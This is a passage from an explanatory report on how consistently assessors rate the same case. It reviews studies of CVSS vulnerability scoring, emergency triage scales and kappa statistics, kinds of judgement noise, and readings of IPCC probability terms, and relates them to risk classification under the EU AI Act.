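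Low self-consistency limits how much different analysts can agree. If analysts don't remember their first answers and their scoring habits don't change, two analysts can't, on average, agree with each other more often than they agree with their own earlier answers. So on these four flaws, a random pair would probably have chosen the same band at most about 57% of the time. A company that replaced its team with one analyst would still get inconsistent scores.

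### Does experience help?

In Wunder and colleagues' study, years of CVSS use made no measurable difference to how many of a participant's answers matched the official ones. Self-rated expertise and FIRST's own course made no measurable difference either, although only about a dozen people had taken the course. Participants who consulted the CVSS documents while scoring were somewhat more accurate, as were those who showed in the quiz that they knew the rules. All the personal factors together explained 12% of the variation in accuracy, or 6.5% after adjusting for the number of factors.

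The study could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience because it measured each person's accuracy on only five answers. One group got 2.7 right on average and the other 3.2, while flipping a coin between the two most popular answers would give about 2.5. Luck plays a large part in a score out of five, so no personal factor could have predicted the scores well.

An earlier experiment did find a benefit. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Software Vulnerability Assessments*, Allodi and colleagues (2020) had 73 people score 30 flaws and compared their scores with those in the national database. The participants were security professionals, information security students and computer science students. According to Wunder and colleagues, the computer science students were the least accurate, but the other two groups also produced a broad range of scores. The experiment left out the scope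 metric because even CVSS's designers had trouble identifying the right answer for it.

The two findings are compatible because Allodi and colleagues compared people who had studied security with people who hadn't, while everyone in the later survey already used CVSS at work. Some knowledge of security probably helps a great deal, and more years of scoring add little for people who already have long experience. Analysts also can't learn the official answer from experience if nobody at work checks scores against the official guidance.

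*An Expert-Based Investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (Holm and Afridi, 2015) reports a larger test of the system's older version 2. Each of the 384 participants scored three flaws that were the same for everyone and seven chosen at random from the database. According to Wunder and colleagues, 38% of the evaluations gave a different severity from the database's.

That 38% measures accuracy against the database, so it isn't directly comparable to the follow-up's 43%, which is how often people departed from their own earlier ratings. The flaws behind Holm and Afridi's figure were mostly chosen at random, so it isn't a product of hand-picked hard cases.

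### The national database and the vendors

Using the database as a reference assumes that its scores are right. Some participants in Wunder and colleagues' study doubted that, and complained that the database doesn't follow the CVSS guidelines strictly.

The database scored the two minor weaknesses in the survey higher than FIRST's rules would. Under those rules, a flaw that causes no damage has a severity of "none". A server that reveals its software version helps an attacker look up known flaws, but this does no damage by itself. Neither does a cookie without the protective setting, which only makes a separate attack easier. The database scored the first at 5.3 and the second at 6.1, both medium.

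Most participants agreed with the database that these weaknesses had some severity, and only 9% and 7% rated them "none". One participant who thought the resulting score was too high falsely entered "physical" as the attack vector to bring it down to low. Another wouldn't answer "none" for confidentiality because they wanted to avoid a score of zero. Both decided on the severity first and chose answers to match, so their scores reflected an overall impression.

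Until recently, many flaws had two official scores. The vendor usually scores flaws in its own product, and NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, used to add a score of its own. The two could differ for any of the reasons above. If a vendor called the scope of an SQL injection flaw unchanged and NIST called it changed, customers would see scores of 7.2 and 9.1 and have to decide which to believe. The vendor knows the product better but has an interest in a low score.

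In April 2026, NIST (2026) announced in *NIST Updates NVD Operations to Address Record CVE Growth* that it would no longer routinely score flaws submitted with a score. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the agency couldn't keep up even after processing nearly 42,000 in a year. The change reduces duplicated effort, as NIST says, but the second scores also routinely checked the vendors' own. Users can still request a second score for a particular flaw. For most other flaws, the vendor's classification of its own product will now stand unless someone objects, much as a provider's does under the AI Act.

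### Systems that measure different things

Organisations can also get conflicting ratings by using different scoring systems. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems, which is chance level. Only five flaws ranked in the top hundred under all four systems.

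These kappas don't mean that anyone made a mistake, because each system answers its own question:

- CVSS rates how severe a flaw is.
- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit it within 30 days.
- The Exploitability Index also estimates the likelihood of exploitation, using the flaw's description and the product's history.
- SSVC, a decision tree, recommends how urgently an organisation should act.

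A flaw can be devastating and still attract no attackers. If CVSS gives it 9.8 and EPSS gives it 1%, both can be right.

Kappa is also a harsh measure for this comparison. The researchers divided each scale into equal bins and counted a match when a flaw landed in the same bin on both scales. EPSS gave only two flaws a probability of 70% or more, while CVSS put more than half of all flaws in its top three bins. The bins would therefore seldom match even if both systems ranked every flaw in the same order. CVSS rankings did, however, have a weak to moderate correlation with those of EPSS and the Exploitability Index.

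*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result, using a model of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. The study compared CVSS, EPSS and SSVC with IronMiner, a commercial score for the threat of exploitation. EPSS, extended to a one-year forecast, had a rank correlation of 0.77 with IronMiner, and both were only moderately correlated with CVSS. This is what one would expect if the systems work reasonably well, since EPSS and IronMiner both measure exploitation, while CVSS measures severity.

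The same study also shows that scores depend on the scoring rules. For 113 flaws scored under both version 2 and version 3 of CVSS, the scores differed by 1.5 points on average and by 5.7 in one case. The average exploitability scores differed by 5.4 points, but that gap is less meaningful because exploitability is scored up to 10 in version 2 and only up to 3.9 in version 3.

A test of assessors' consistency therefore has to keep the question and the rules fixed, as Wunder and colleagues did. Two lawyers disagree if they reach different answers about the same product under Article 6. Comparing a model's capability rating with the legal category of a product built on it can't show disagreement, because the two assessments involve different questions and rules.

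Systems that measure different things can still be poor at their own tasks. EPSS predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw, so anyone can compare its predictions with what happens. Among the flaws in Koscinski and colleagues' sample that attackers are known to have exploited, fewer than 20% ever had an EPSS score above 50% before the US government listed them as exploited. A CVSS severity score doesn't predict a particular event, so there is no equally direct way to find out which of two analysts was right.

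### Have new versions helped?

FIRST tried to fix the disputed questions in version 3.1, which kept the formula of version 3.0 but clarified several definitions. These included attack vector and scope, according to a FIRST statement quoted by SecurityWeek. Wunder and colleagues' participants used version 3.1 and still disagreed on both, though about 30% of them had never opened the documents containing the clearer definitions.

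CVSS version 4.0, from 2023, removes scope. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, analysts now rate the impact on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system separately from the impact on those of other systems. Three questions about damage to other systems therefore replace the old yes-or-no question. User interaction now has three possible answers instead of two, and visiting an infected page generally counts as "passive" interaction. This should settle much of the disagreement over stored cross-site scripting.

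Another change, according to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), is that scores are now based on the worst case for current threats and the user's own environment unless someone supplies better information. Two organisations that supply none will get the same score, but an organisation that does supply it may get a lower score for the same flaw.

Removing scope may help less than it seems to, because analysts still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends and another begins, which was much of what made scope difficult. For example, an analyst will report harm to visitors' browsers as damage to another system only if they consider the browsers separate from the web server. The new questions are at least about something concrete, and an analyst who sees only slight damage to another system can say so.

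Wunder and colleagues collected their data before CVSS version 4.0 existed, so their results can't show whether that version improved agreement. The high agreement in the AIVSS test is at most weak evidence that it did. The assessors in that test answered 11 CVSS questions, the same number as in version 4.0, but the final bands also depended on other factors, and the researchers didn't repeat the ratings under version 3.1 for comparison.

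### Why analysts keep using it

Most analysts know that CVSS scores vary and use them anyway. About three quarters of the participants in Wunder and colleagues' study agreed that CVSS is useful for managing vulnerabilities, and over 70% wanted to keep using it. The study's headline figure is that 85% find CVSS inconsistent. In the detailed results, an overwhelming majority agreed that scores depend on who calculates them, but just under half agreed that there is too much inconsistency, so many analysts evidently consider the variation tolerable.

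People who had abandoned CVSS couldn't take part in the survey, so the results are probably too favourable to it. Still, the participants had sensible reasons for valuing CVSS. Customers recognise the scores, and several participants found them useful for communicating severity or as a rough guide to what to fix first. A score of 7.8 that could have been 8.8 does little harm for those purposes. The variation matters more when a company sets deadlines by severity band, for example by fixing critical flaws within days and high ones within a month.

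Colleagues always or often review the scores of 55% of the participants, and most participants ask a co-worker when they are unsure. This may catch careless errors, but colleagues who share their company's interpretation of scope will approve each other's mistakes.

Perhaps the best argument for CVSS is that readers can easily see where assessors disagree. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the eight answers behind it, written as a short string of letters. If one organisation scores a flaw at 7.2 and another at 9.1, a reader can compare the strings and see that they differ only on scope. One participant liked CVSS's questions but disliked its scoring, which seems reasonable because the answers are much more informative than the number. The comparison requires two sets of answers, however, and NIST's change means that fewer flaws will have them.

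## How consistently do triage nurses rate the same patient?

Triage nurses sort emergency patients by urgency soon after they arrive. Two nurses who rate the same patient usually choose the same level or the one next to it. Across published studies, exact matches range from a little over half of ratings to about 90%, and most kappas fall between 0.55 and 0.90. Assessors have rarely agreed this well on the legal category of an AI system. But nurses can agree on the wrong level, and on standard written cases they misclassify about two patients in five.

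### Four questions and five levels

Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts the share at 94%. The nurse answers up to four questions in a fixed order:

- **A.** Does the patient need immediate lifesaving treatment, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
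- **B.** Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused or drowsy, or is there severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
- **C.** How many kinds of resources will staff need before they can admit the patient or send them home? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5.
- **D.** Are the vital signs outside their limits? For an adult, these are a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

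At C, the nurse counts types of resource, not individual tests. Three blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Tablets, crutches and simple dressings don't count.

One of the handbook's examples is a 57-year-old who has been coughing for several days and had a fever the night before. The patient doesn't need lifesaving treatment, and nothing yet points to a high-risk situation, confusion or severe distress, so the nurse moves past steps A and B. A chest X-ray and blood tests would count as two resources, which means level 3. The nurse then measures 26 breaths a minute and an oxygen saturation of 90%, both outside the limits, and moves the patient up to level 2.

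The same patient might have been level 1 with a saturation of 89%, because the handbook's examples for that level include a reading below 90% with other signs of breathing trouble. In another of its examples, a 34-year-old with abdominal pain and vomiting remains at level 3 despite a pulse of 102, because the pulse is only slightly high and the other vital signs are normal. But the same chapter recommends level 2 if any vital sign stays out of range, so two nurses could choose different levels for this patient and both cite the handbook.

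Nurses can also disagree about the resource count. According to the handbook, a patient should need the same general resources in any hospital, but a healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 in departments that routinely take a throat culture and level 5 in those that don't.

Nurses have also tended to choose levels according to how many beds were free. The 2023 edition dropped two questions from B, partly so that a patient who belongs in level 2 gets that level even if the department is full.

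### Pooled results for four scales

Three other five-level scales are widely used. The Manchester Triage System has 52 flowcharts for different complaints, such as shortness of breath in children. The Canadian and Australasian scales describe the patients who belong at each level.

Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, combined 13 studies of children's triage and found an overall coefficient of 0.727, with a 95% interval of 0.650 to 0.790. They also pooled the weighted kappas for each scale:

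| Scale | Pooled weighted kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ESI | 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| Manchester | 0.76 | 0.52 to 0.88 |
| Canadian | 0.57 | 0.37 to 0.72 |
| Australasian | 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.30 |

The table is weak evidence for ranking the scales. All the studies of the Canadian scale took place in Canada and all those of the Australasian scale in Australia, so the table compares countries, nurses and sets of cases as well as scales. The Manchester figure comes from a single Dutch study with two sets of ratings. For the ESI, two studies raised the pooled unweighted kappa from 0.672 to 0.787. The results also vary far more between studies than chance would explain, so an average of 0.727 is a poor prediction for any particular hospital.

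Evidence from outside children's triage shows the same pattern for two of the scales. *The reliability of the Manchester Triage System (MTS)* (2017) pools seven studies and reports a figure of 0.751. *The Australasian Triage Scale Level 5 Criteria may need to be revised* (Mirhaghi and Ebrahimi, 2017) cites a pooled figure of 0.390 for the Australasian scale.

Mirhaghi and Ebrahimi also suggest that the Australasian figure is low because levels 4 and 5 share the same physiological criteria, so a patient with normal breathing, circulation and consciousness could go in either. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* reproduces results from an Australian study that fit this explanation fairly well. In that study, 31 nurses rated ten written cases, and agreement was 79% for level 3, 55% for level 4 and 39% for level 5.

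Still, nurses can apply the Australasian scale consistently. In *Comparison of Reliability and Validity of the Chinese Four-Level and Three-District Triage* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), 12 nurses in a Chinese hospital used the scale on live patients, and weighted kappa was 0.731.

The quality of the older studies is another reason for caution. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* rated nine of the ten studies it used to assess reliability as low quality and the other as medium, mostly because their patients and nurses were unrepresentative or poorly described.

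### Switzerland, Iran and Malaysia

In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015) gave 69 nurses at four Swiss hospitals the same 30 written cases from an earlier edition of the ESI handbook. The nurses worked alone, had an hour, and could look at a printed copy of the algorithm. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.78 (interval 0.74 to 0.81), just short of the 0.800 that Krippendorff recommends.

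The nurses chose the handbook's level in only 59.6% of ratings. They chose a less urgent level (undertriage) in 26.8% and a more urgent one (overtriage) in 13.6%. Even so, 78% of the nurses felt confident or very confident about their answers.

*The Emergency Severity Index, version 4, for pediatric triage* (Jafari-Rouhi, Sardashti and colleagues, 2013) reports two tests at a children's hospital in Tabriz, Iran. In the first, nurses rated 20 written cases, with a kappa of 0.84. In the second, a nurse and a physician rated 1,104 children who came to the emergency department. They chose the same level for 964 of them (87.3%), with a kappa of 0.82. Of the 140 disagreements, 97 were by one level, 38 by two and five by three. Almost half were between level 4, for children expected to need one resource, and level 5, for those expected to need none.

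This is one of the best results for live patients, but the two ratings weren't fully independent. The physicians weren't told the nurse's level, but the hospital sent every child a nurse placed in level 1 or 2 straight to the resuscitation unit. The physician rated the child there, and so could tell roughly what the nurse had decided. The nurses and physicians had also worked together for at least a year, so they may have shared habits that another hospital's staff would not.

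In *Validity and Reliability of Emergency Severity Index and Conventional Three-Tier Triage System*, Lim, Ab Wahab and Kueh (2020) compared the ESI with the red, yellow and green zones that their Malaysian hospital had used for decades. Junior paramedics rated patients at the counter, and senior paramedics later rated the same patients from photocopied notes. Kappa was 0.81 for 280 patients rated with the three zones and 0.75 for 262 different patients rated with the ESI.

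The senior paramedics couldn't see or question the patients. This could have lowered agreement, because the notes left out useful signs, or raised it, because the notes contained only what the junior paramedic had thought worth writing down.

### Does weighted kappa exaggerate agreement?

Many triage studies report weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Amir Mirhaghi, a co-author of the paediatric meta-analysis, thinks this makes triage look much more reliable than it is. His *Comment on Alquraini et al* (2015) criticises a Saudi study of the Canadian scale, *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)* (Alquraini, Awad and Hijazi, 2015). In that study, ten nurses rated 160 cases based on real patients. Kappa with quadratic weights was 0.871, but raw agreement was between 52% and 61% at every level.

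Both figures can be correct. The earlier example of 100 systems with 52 exact matches had a quadratic kappa of 0.88 and an unweighted kappa of 0.40. The Saudi study's unweighted kappa was probably also around 0.4, though few readers would guess that from 0.871.

Mirhaghi adds that having few very urgent or very mild patients in the sample inflated kappa further, because it left little chance of extreme disagreements. This part of the objection is weaker, because a narrow mix of cases usually lowers kappa.

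The Tabriz and Malaysian studies published their full tables of ratings, so it is possible to calculate kappa with and without weights for the same patients:

| Ratings | Same level | Unweighted kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESI, Tabriz | 87% | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| ESI, Malaysia | 83% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Three levels, Malaysia | 92% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

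Mirhaghi is right that quadratic weights raise kappa. Here they add between 0.04 and 0.14, and they add most for the Malaysian ESI ratings, where all 45 disagreements were by a single level. Lim and colleagues describe their 0.75 as weighted, but their table gives that figure only for unweighted kappa. The gap between weighted and unweighted kappa in the Saudi study was probably several times larger, so it isn't typical.

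In the paediatric meta-analysis, the pooled figures were 0.736 with weights and 0.689 without them. This smaller gap is hard to interpret because the two figures come largely from different studies.

Neither version of kappa directly measures agreement on the most important decision, whether a patient can safely wait. In the ESI, that decision is the choice between levels 2 and 3. Van Veen and Moll consider confusing levels 1 and 2 less clinically important than placing a level 2 patient in level 3, 4 or 5.

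If levels 1 and 2 count as "urgent" and the rest as "not urgent", kappa is 0.91 for the Tabriz ratings and 0.80 for the Malaysian ones. Each is higher than the unweighted kappa for the same ratings on all five levels, so the weighting didn't mask serious disagreement about who is urgent. For Malaysia, though, the quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.89 clearly overstates the agreement. The senior paramedics considered 37 patients urgent, and the juniors had put eight of them in level 3.

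Other studies show how little readers can learn from a single coefficient. In Howlett and Atkinson's *A Method for Reviewing the Accuracy and Reliability of a Five-Level Triage* (2012), a trained nurse used the Canadian scale to re-rate 2,838 patients from one month's charts and 3,091 from another's. The nurse found inconsistent triage in only 14% and 16% of cases, yet kappa was about 0.60. This hospital had much higher percent agreement than the Saudi nurses but a much lower kappa.

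*Emergency Severity index* (Mirhaghi et al., 2015) reports 79% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 among nurses, compared with 85% and 0.81 among experts. If both are ordinary kappas, the agreement expected by chance was about 54% for the nurses and 21% for the experts. Most of the difference in kappa therefore seems to come from how evenly each group's ratings were spread over the triage levels, rather than from the experts' six extra percentage points of agreement.

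*How to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability of Ratings Made on Ordinal Scales* (Yarnold, 2014) reanalyzes ratings of 200 patients by ten assessors, five using the ESI and five using the Canadian scale. Their agreement was almost perfect according to earlier analyses, but only moderate by Yarnold's method. Yarnold works for a company named after that method, so this isn't a neutral comparison of the statistics.

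### Three levels or five?

In the Malaysian study, the three-level system had more exact matches and a higher unweighted kappa than the ESI, as one might expect with fewer levels to choose from. With linear weights, however, the two systems tie at 0.82, and with quadratic weights the ESI is ahead. The weights give less credit for a one-level disagreement on a three-level scale because it covers half the distance from top to bottom.

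The comparison wasn't quite fair to the ESI either, because the paramedics had used the three zones for years but had taken only four hours of classes on the ESI. They also rated different patients in different months.

In other comparisons, agreement was higher with five levels. Lim and colleagues cite an American study by Travers and colleagues in which agreement was 0.68 for the five-level ESI and 0.53 for a three-level system. Zhu and colleagues tested two scales on 254 live patients and found a weighted kappa of 0.731 for the five-level Australasian scale and 0.686 for a four-level Chinese one, although the confidence intervals overlap.

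There is no good evidence that using fewer levels makes triage more consistent. With three broad levels, each boundary may be harder to define. For example, the Malaysian yellow zone covers stable patients who need some treatment and tests, and assessors have to decide how much is "some". Under the ESI, they count the resources they expect the patient to need, such as lab tests or imaging.

### Written cases and live patients

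In studies that used both, nurses usually agreed more about written cases than about patients in front of them:

| Study | Written cases | Live patients |
|---|---|---|
| ESI, children, United States | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.59 |
| ESI, children, five sites | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Manchester, children, Netherlands | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| ESI, children, Tabriz | 0.84 | 0.82 |

In three of the four studies, agreement was lower for live patients than for written cases, by about 0.2 or more. The first and third rows come from van Veen and Moll's review. The second row covers *Reliability and validity of the emergency severity index for pediatric triage* (2009), which tested 40 written cases and 100 patients at each site. Its kappas are as quoted by Jafari-Rouhi and colleagues.

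Written cases remove one source of disagreement, because every nurse gets the same facts. Two nurses at a bedside may ask different questions, and a child may be calmer for one than for the other. An even spread of cases over the five levels also raises chance-corrected measures of agreement. The handbook cases in the Swiss study were spread almost evenly, with between five and seven at each level. Real patients cluster at some levels, and only four of the 262 patients in the Malaysian ESI sample were level 1. The gap in the table therefore isn't evidence that nurses take less care with real patients.

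The pooled figures in the paediatric meta-analysis are much closer, at 0.740 for written cases and 0.709 for live patients, but they combine different scales and countries. Ebrahimi and colleagues also cite a study by Worster and colleagues that found the opposite, with 0.9 for live patients and 0.76 for written cases. They suggest that nurses get clues from a real patient that a written description leaves out. This is plausible for adults who are visibly ill, and may partly explain why the results conflict.

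Most studies of AI risk categories have used short written descriptions. If the pattern in the table also held for AI risk categories, assessors who had to gather their own facts about a product would agree less than those studies suggest.

### Nurses can agree on the wrong level

The Swiss results show that nurses can agree with each other and still be wrong. Agreement (alpha) was 0.80 at hospital B, slightly higher than the 0.78 at hospital A. But the nurses at hospital B recognised only 14% of level 1 cases, compared with 54% at hospital A. One level 1 case described a patient with chronic lung disease, shortness of breath and a fever. Of the 69 nurses, 68 gave it a less urgent level. If nearly all of them chose level 2, this case would have had some of the highest agreement in the study, despite the wrong rating.

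Across all four hospitals, accuracy was 43% for level 1, 48% for level 2, and between 63% and 73% for the other three levels. A larger international study found almost the same pattern. According to JournalFeed's *ESI*, a summary of that study, 87 nurses in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates correctly triaged 59% of 25 standard cases. They undertriaged 27.6% and overtriaged 13.2%. Accuracy was 44% for the most urgent cases and 76% for those of middling urgency.

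Weighted kappa can be high even when many ratings differ from an answer key, just as it can be high when nurses often disagree. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the reference level in only 72% of 50 cases, but its weighted kappa with the reference was 0.902.

An answer key reflects the opinion of the people who wrote it, so some researchers check triage against what happened to the patients. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) combined 27 studies of 510,777 adults. Nurses had assigned urgent levels to 81.8% of patients who died within a short period and 81.5% of those who went to intensive care. They had assigned the rest, almost one in five, to levels for patients who are supposed to be able to wait. Among patients who died, the share assigned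 urgent levels ranged from 46% to 100%.

A much larger American study found worse results. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 hospitals between 2016 and 2020. They estimate that nurses assigned the wrong level in about a third of visits and that triage identified only 66% of critically ill patients. These figures are probably closer to everyday practice, because most of the studies Wandl and colleagues combined came from single academic hospitals.

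Triage with the Manchester system has similar problems. Van Veen and Moll describe a study of 17,600 children in which the urgency level nurses assigned matched an independent standard for only 34%. The level was too urgent for 54% and not urgent enough for 12%.

Outcomes are an imperfect standard too. A patient can look well at triage and deteriorate the next day, so some of the "errors" reflect changes that no nurse could have predicted in a few minutes. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may need lifesaving treatment at once and go home a few hours later. The ESI handbook rates that patient level 1, but a study based on intensive care admissions would count the rating as a false alarm.

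Other errors may come from biases that nurses share. The handbook cites research in which Black patients in the US veterans' health system received less urgent triage levels than white patients, and several studies in which nurses underestimated how ill older people were. If every nurse in a department makes the same mistake about the same patients, their ratings will still agree, so a high level of agreement won't reveal the mistake.

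### What helps triage nurses agree

The assessors in triage studies have much more in common than the lawyers, engineers and ethicists who have classified AI systems. All 69 Swiss nurses worked in emergency departments and had learned the ESI in a course of three or four hours. Assessors may not need to share a profession to agree, though. In the paediatric meta-analysis, the pooled kappa was 0.747 for pairs of nurses and 0.769 for pairs of a nurse and a physician. The second figure is very uncertain, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.97, but the Tabriz study also found high agreement between nurses and physicians.

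The ESI fits on one page, and a nurse never has to answer more than four questions. The Manchester system has 52 flowcharts but similar pooled agreement, so brevity alone can't explain the consistency. In both systems, each answer leads to the next step and eventually to one level. Mirhaghi argues that descriptive scales such as the Canadian one leave nurses freer to decide for themselves, which would explain some of the Canadian scale's lower agreement.

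Much of the evidence is also easy to observe. Two nurses who count a patient's breaths should get nearly the same number, and the handbook defines more than 20 a minute as high for an adult. Nurses do worse where the algorithm relies on judgement. The handbook reports that they are about 43% accurate on question B, which asks whether a situation is high-risk. That question is the part of the ESI most like deciding whether an AI system poses a "significant risk of harm".

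Finally, triage nurses get a lot of practice. The four Swiss hospitals had roughly 700 to 2,500 emergency visits a year per triage nurse, while the appliedAI team classified 106 AI systems in its whole study. Practice probably helps nurses form the same habits, but the evidence that it makes them more accurate is weak. Swiss nurses with more than three years of ESI experience were right 67% of the time, compared with 58% for those with a year or less, and that difference could be due to chance. The Malaysian paramedics reached a kappa of 0.75 even though they were new to the ESI.

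## Why do assessors disagree, and do the same causes apply to AI systems?

Assessors disagree because they have different facts about a case, read the rule's words differently, hold different values, are stricter or more lenient overall, judge differently from day to day, or gain from a particular answer. All six causes can affect AI risk categories. Self-interest probably matters more for AI systems than in triage, because the company that sells an AI system usually chooses the system's category.

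The causes need different remedies. A clearer definition of "safety component" can help assessors who agree about the product but read the definition differently. An assessor who doesn't know what the product does may need a longer product description instead. Neither remedy will do much to change the mind of a provider that wants a low rating.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgements "noise" and divide it into three types. The strategy+business article *How noisy is your company* gives an example of each. Level noise is a difference between people's averages, as when some judges give longer sentences for bank robbery than others. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when underwriters suggest different prices for the same insurance policy. Occasion noise is variation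 in one person's judgements, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

These made-up ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, show all three:

| | CV ranker | Exam monitor | Support chatbot | Route planner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A, Monday | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Assessor B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Assessor C | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Assessor A, Friday | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

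B rates every system one level above A's Monday rating, which is level noise. C has the same average as A but considers the chatbot riskier than the exam monitor, which is pattern noise. A had changed the ratings of two systems by Friday, which is occasion noise. If duties begin at level 3, A would impose them on two systems on Monday and three on Friday, while B would impose them on all four. C would impose them on two, but only the CV ranker is also on A's Monday list.

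Level noise is the easiest to correct. Subtracting one from each of B's ratings gives A's Monday ratings exactly. But discovering that B is strict requires a number of systems that both B and other assessors have rated, and a small company's compliance officer might only ever classify three products. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not make C's ratings match A's. Researchers also can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise if each assessor rates each case only once, as in most of the AI studies.

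Noise can be larger than the real differences between cases. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance review reflects the employee's actual performance. Level noise was clear among the legal assessors in AIReg-Bench, as was occasion noise among the security analysts who re-rated flaws after nine months.

### Do better facts remove the disagreement?

Safety engineers have studied disagreement between assessors who use risk matrices, tables with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The assessor picks a level for each, and the cell where they meet gives the risk category. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes a warning of "significant variation between raters" from the international standard for risk assessment techniques.

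In *Are We Objective?*, Kosovac, Davidson and Malano surveyed 77 staff at four Melbourne water authorities. Everyone scored the risk of the same seven hypothetical projects using their own authority's method. Four projects were familiar, such as replacing a pipe along a busy road, and three were unfamiliar, such as treating water with radiation. Scores varied widely on every project, even within a single authority and with outliers excluded.

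Missing facts probably explain part of the disagreement. *How subjective is technical risk assessment?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, points out that each project description was only a couple of paragraphs long. To score the pipe replacement, people had to imagine the excavation, the traffic and the precautions their authority would take, then reduce everything to one number. Three of the authorities also multiplied likelihood by severity, which magnified small differences. Rating both at 4 instead of 3 raises the score from 9 to 16.

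Carvalho and Melo, in *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, gave their assessors much more information. The 44 analysts all received the same descriptions, photographs and videos of six hazards in an airbag factory, including slipping, noise and being hit by a forklift. They rated the hazards using four different matrices. Krippendorff's alpha between analysts was still only 0 to 0.3. Five months later, 39 of them rated the hazards again, and alpha between each analyst's first and second ratings was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. Experience and expertise made no relevant difference.

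So assessors can disagree even when they have full information. The analysts often departed from their own earlier ratings (occasion noise), and they agreed even less with each other, which suggests lasting differences between people as well. The alphas may understate agreement, because six hazards are a small and fairly uniform sample. For the hazards of noise, falling objects and physical overload, over 80% of severity ratings matched under two of the matrices, although the alphas for severity were only 0.25 to 0.5.

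The analysts agreed somewhat less about likelihood than about severity. This suggests that assessors may disagree about the Article 6(3) exemption, which applies only if a system poses no "significant risk" of harm. An assessor can look up what a CV ranker does but has to estimate how often it will wrongly reject someone.

### How likely is "likely"?

Unclear legal terms accounted for many of the doubtful cases in appliedAI's study of 106 systems. Even ordinary words cause problems, as research on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) shows. The panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%.

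Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among readers who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the panel's upper limit. (Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, which may have confused some people.)

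Individual readers interpreted a word fairly consistently from one sentence to the next, so most of the variation was between people. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change didn't systematically explain it. Two assessors could therefore agree that a tool has a 20% chance of causing harm and still describe it in different words, even if both were careful.

Readers who could open the panel's table of definitions at any time still gave ranges that lay fully within the official ones only 13.5% of the time, compared with 6.1% for readers without the table. Printing the numbers next to the words worked better, reducing the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

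The misreading also occurs in other languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people placed the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of readings matched the panel's meaning, compared with 40% when people saw the numbers. The numbers also made interpretations more similar across languages. This matters for the AI Act because it is equally binding in all 24 official EU languages and gives no numerical range for "significant".

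Part of the problem was the panel's definitions. When Budescu and others derived cut-offs from the way Americans use the words, about 40% of British and Australian readers' estimates fell within them, compared with 26% for the official cut-offs. Some of the improvement may come from wider ranges, which include more estimates. Still, assessors will probably ignore a definition more often if it conflicts with how they normally use the word.

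These were ordinary readers interpreting someone else's words, and lawyers may do better with a term they have studied. But legal assessors also face a difficulty that Budescu, Broomell and Por identified in the climate reports. People who disagree about whether a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation is very unlikely may disagree about the probability, or about what counts as large and abrupt. Assessors applying the phrase "significant risk of harm to fundamental rights" can likewise disagree about how probable the harm is, or about what counts as such harm.

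### When assessors agree on the numbers

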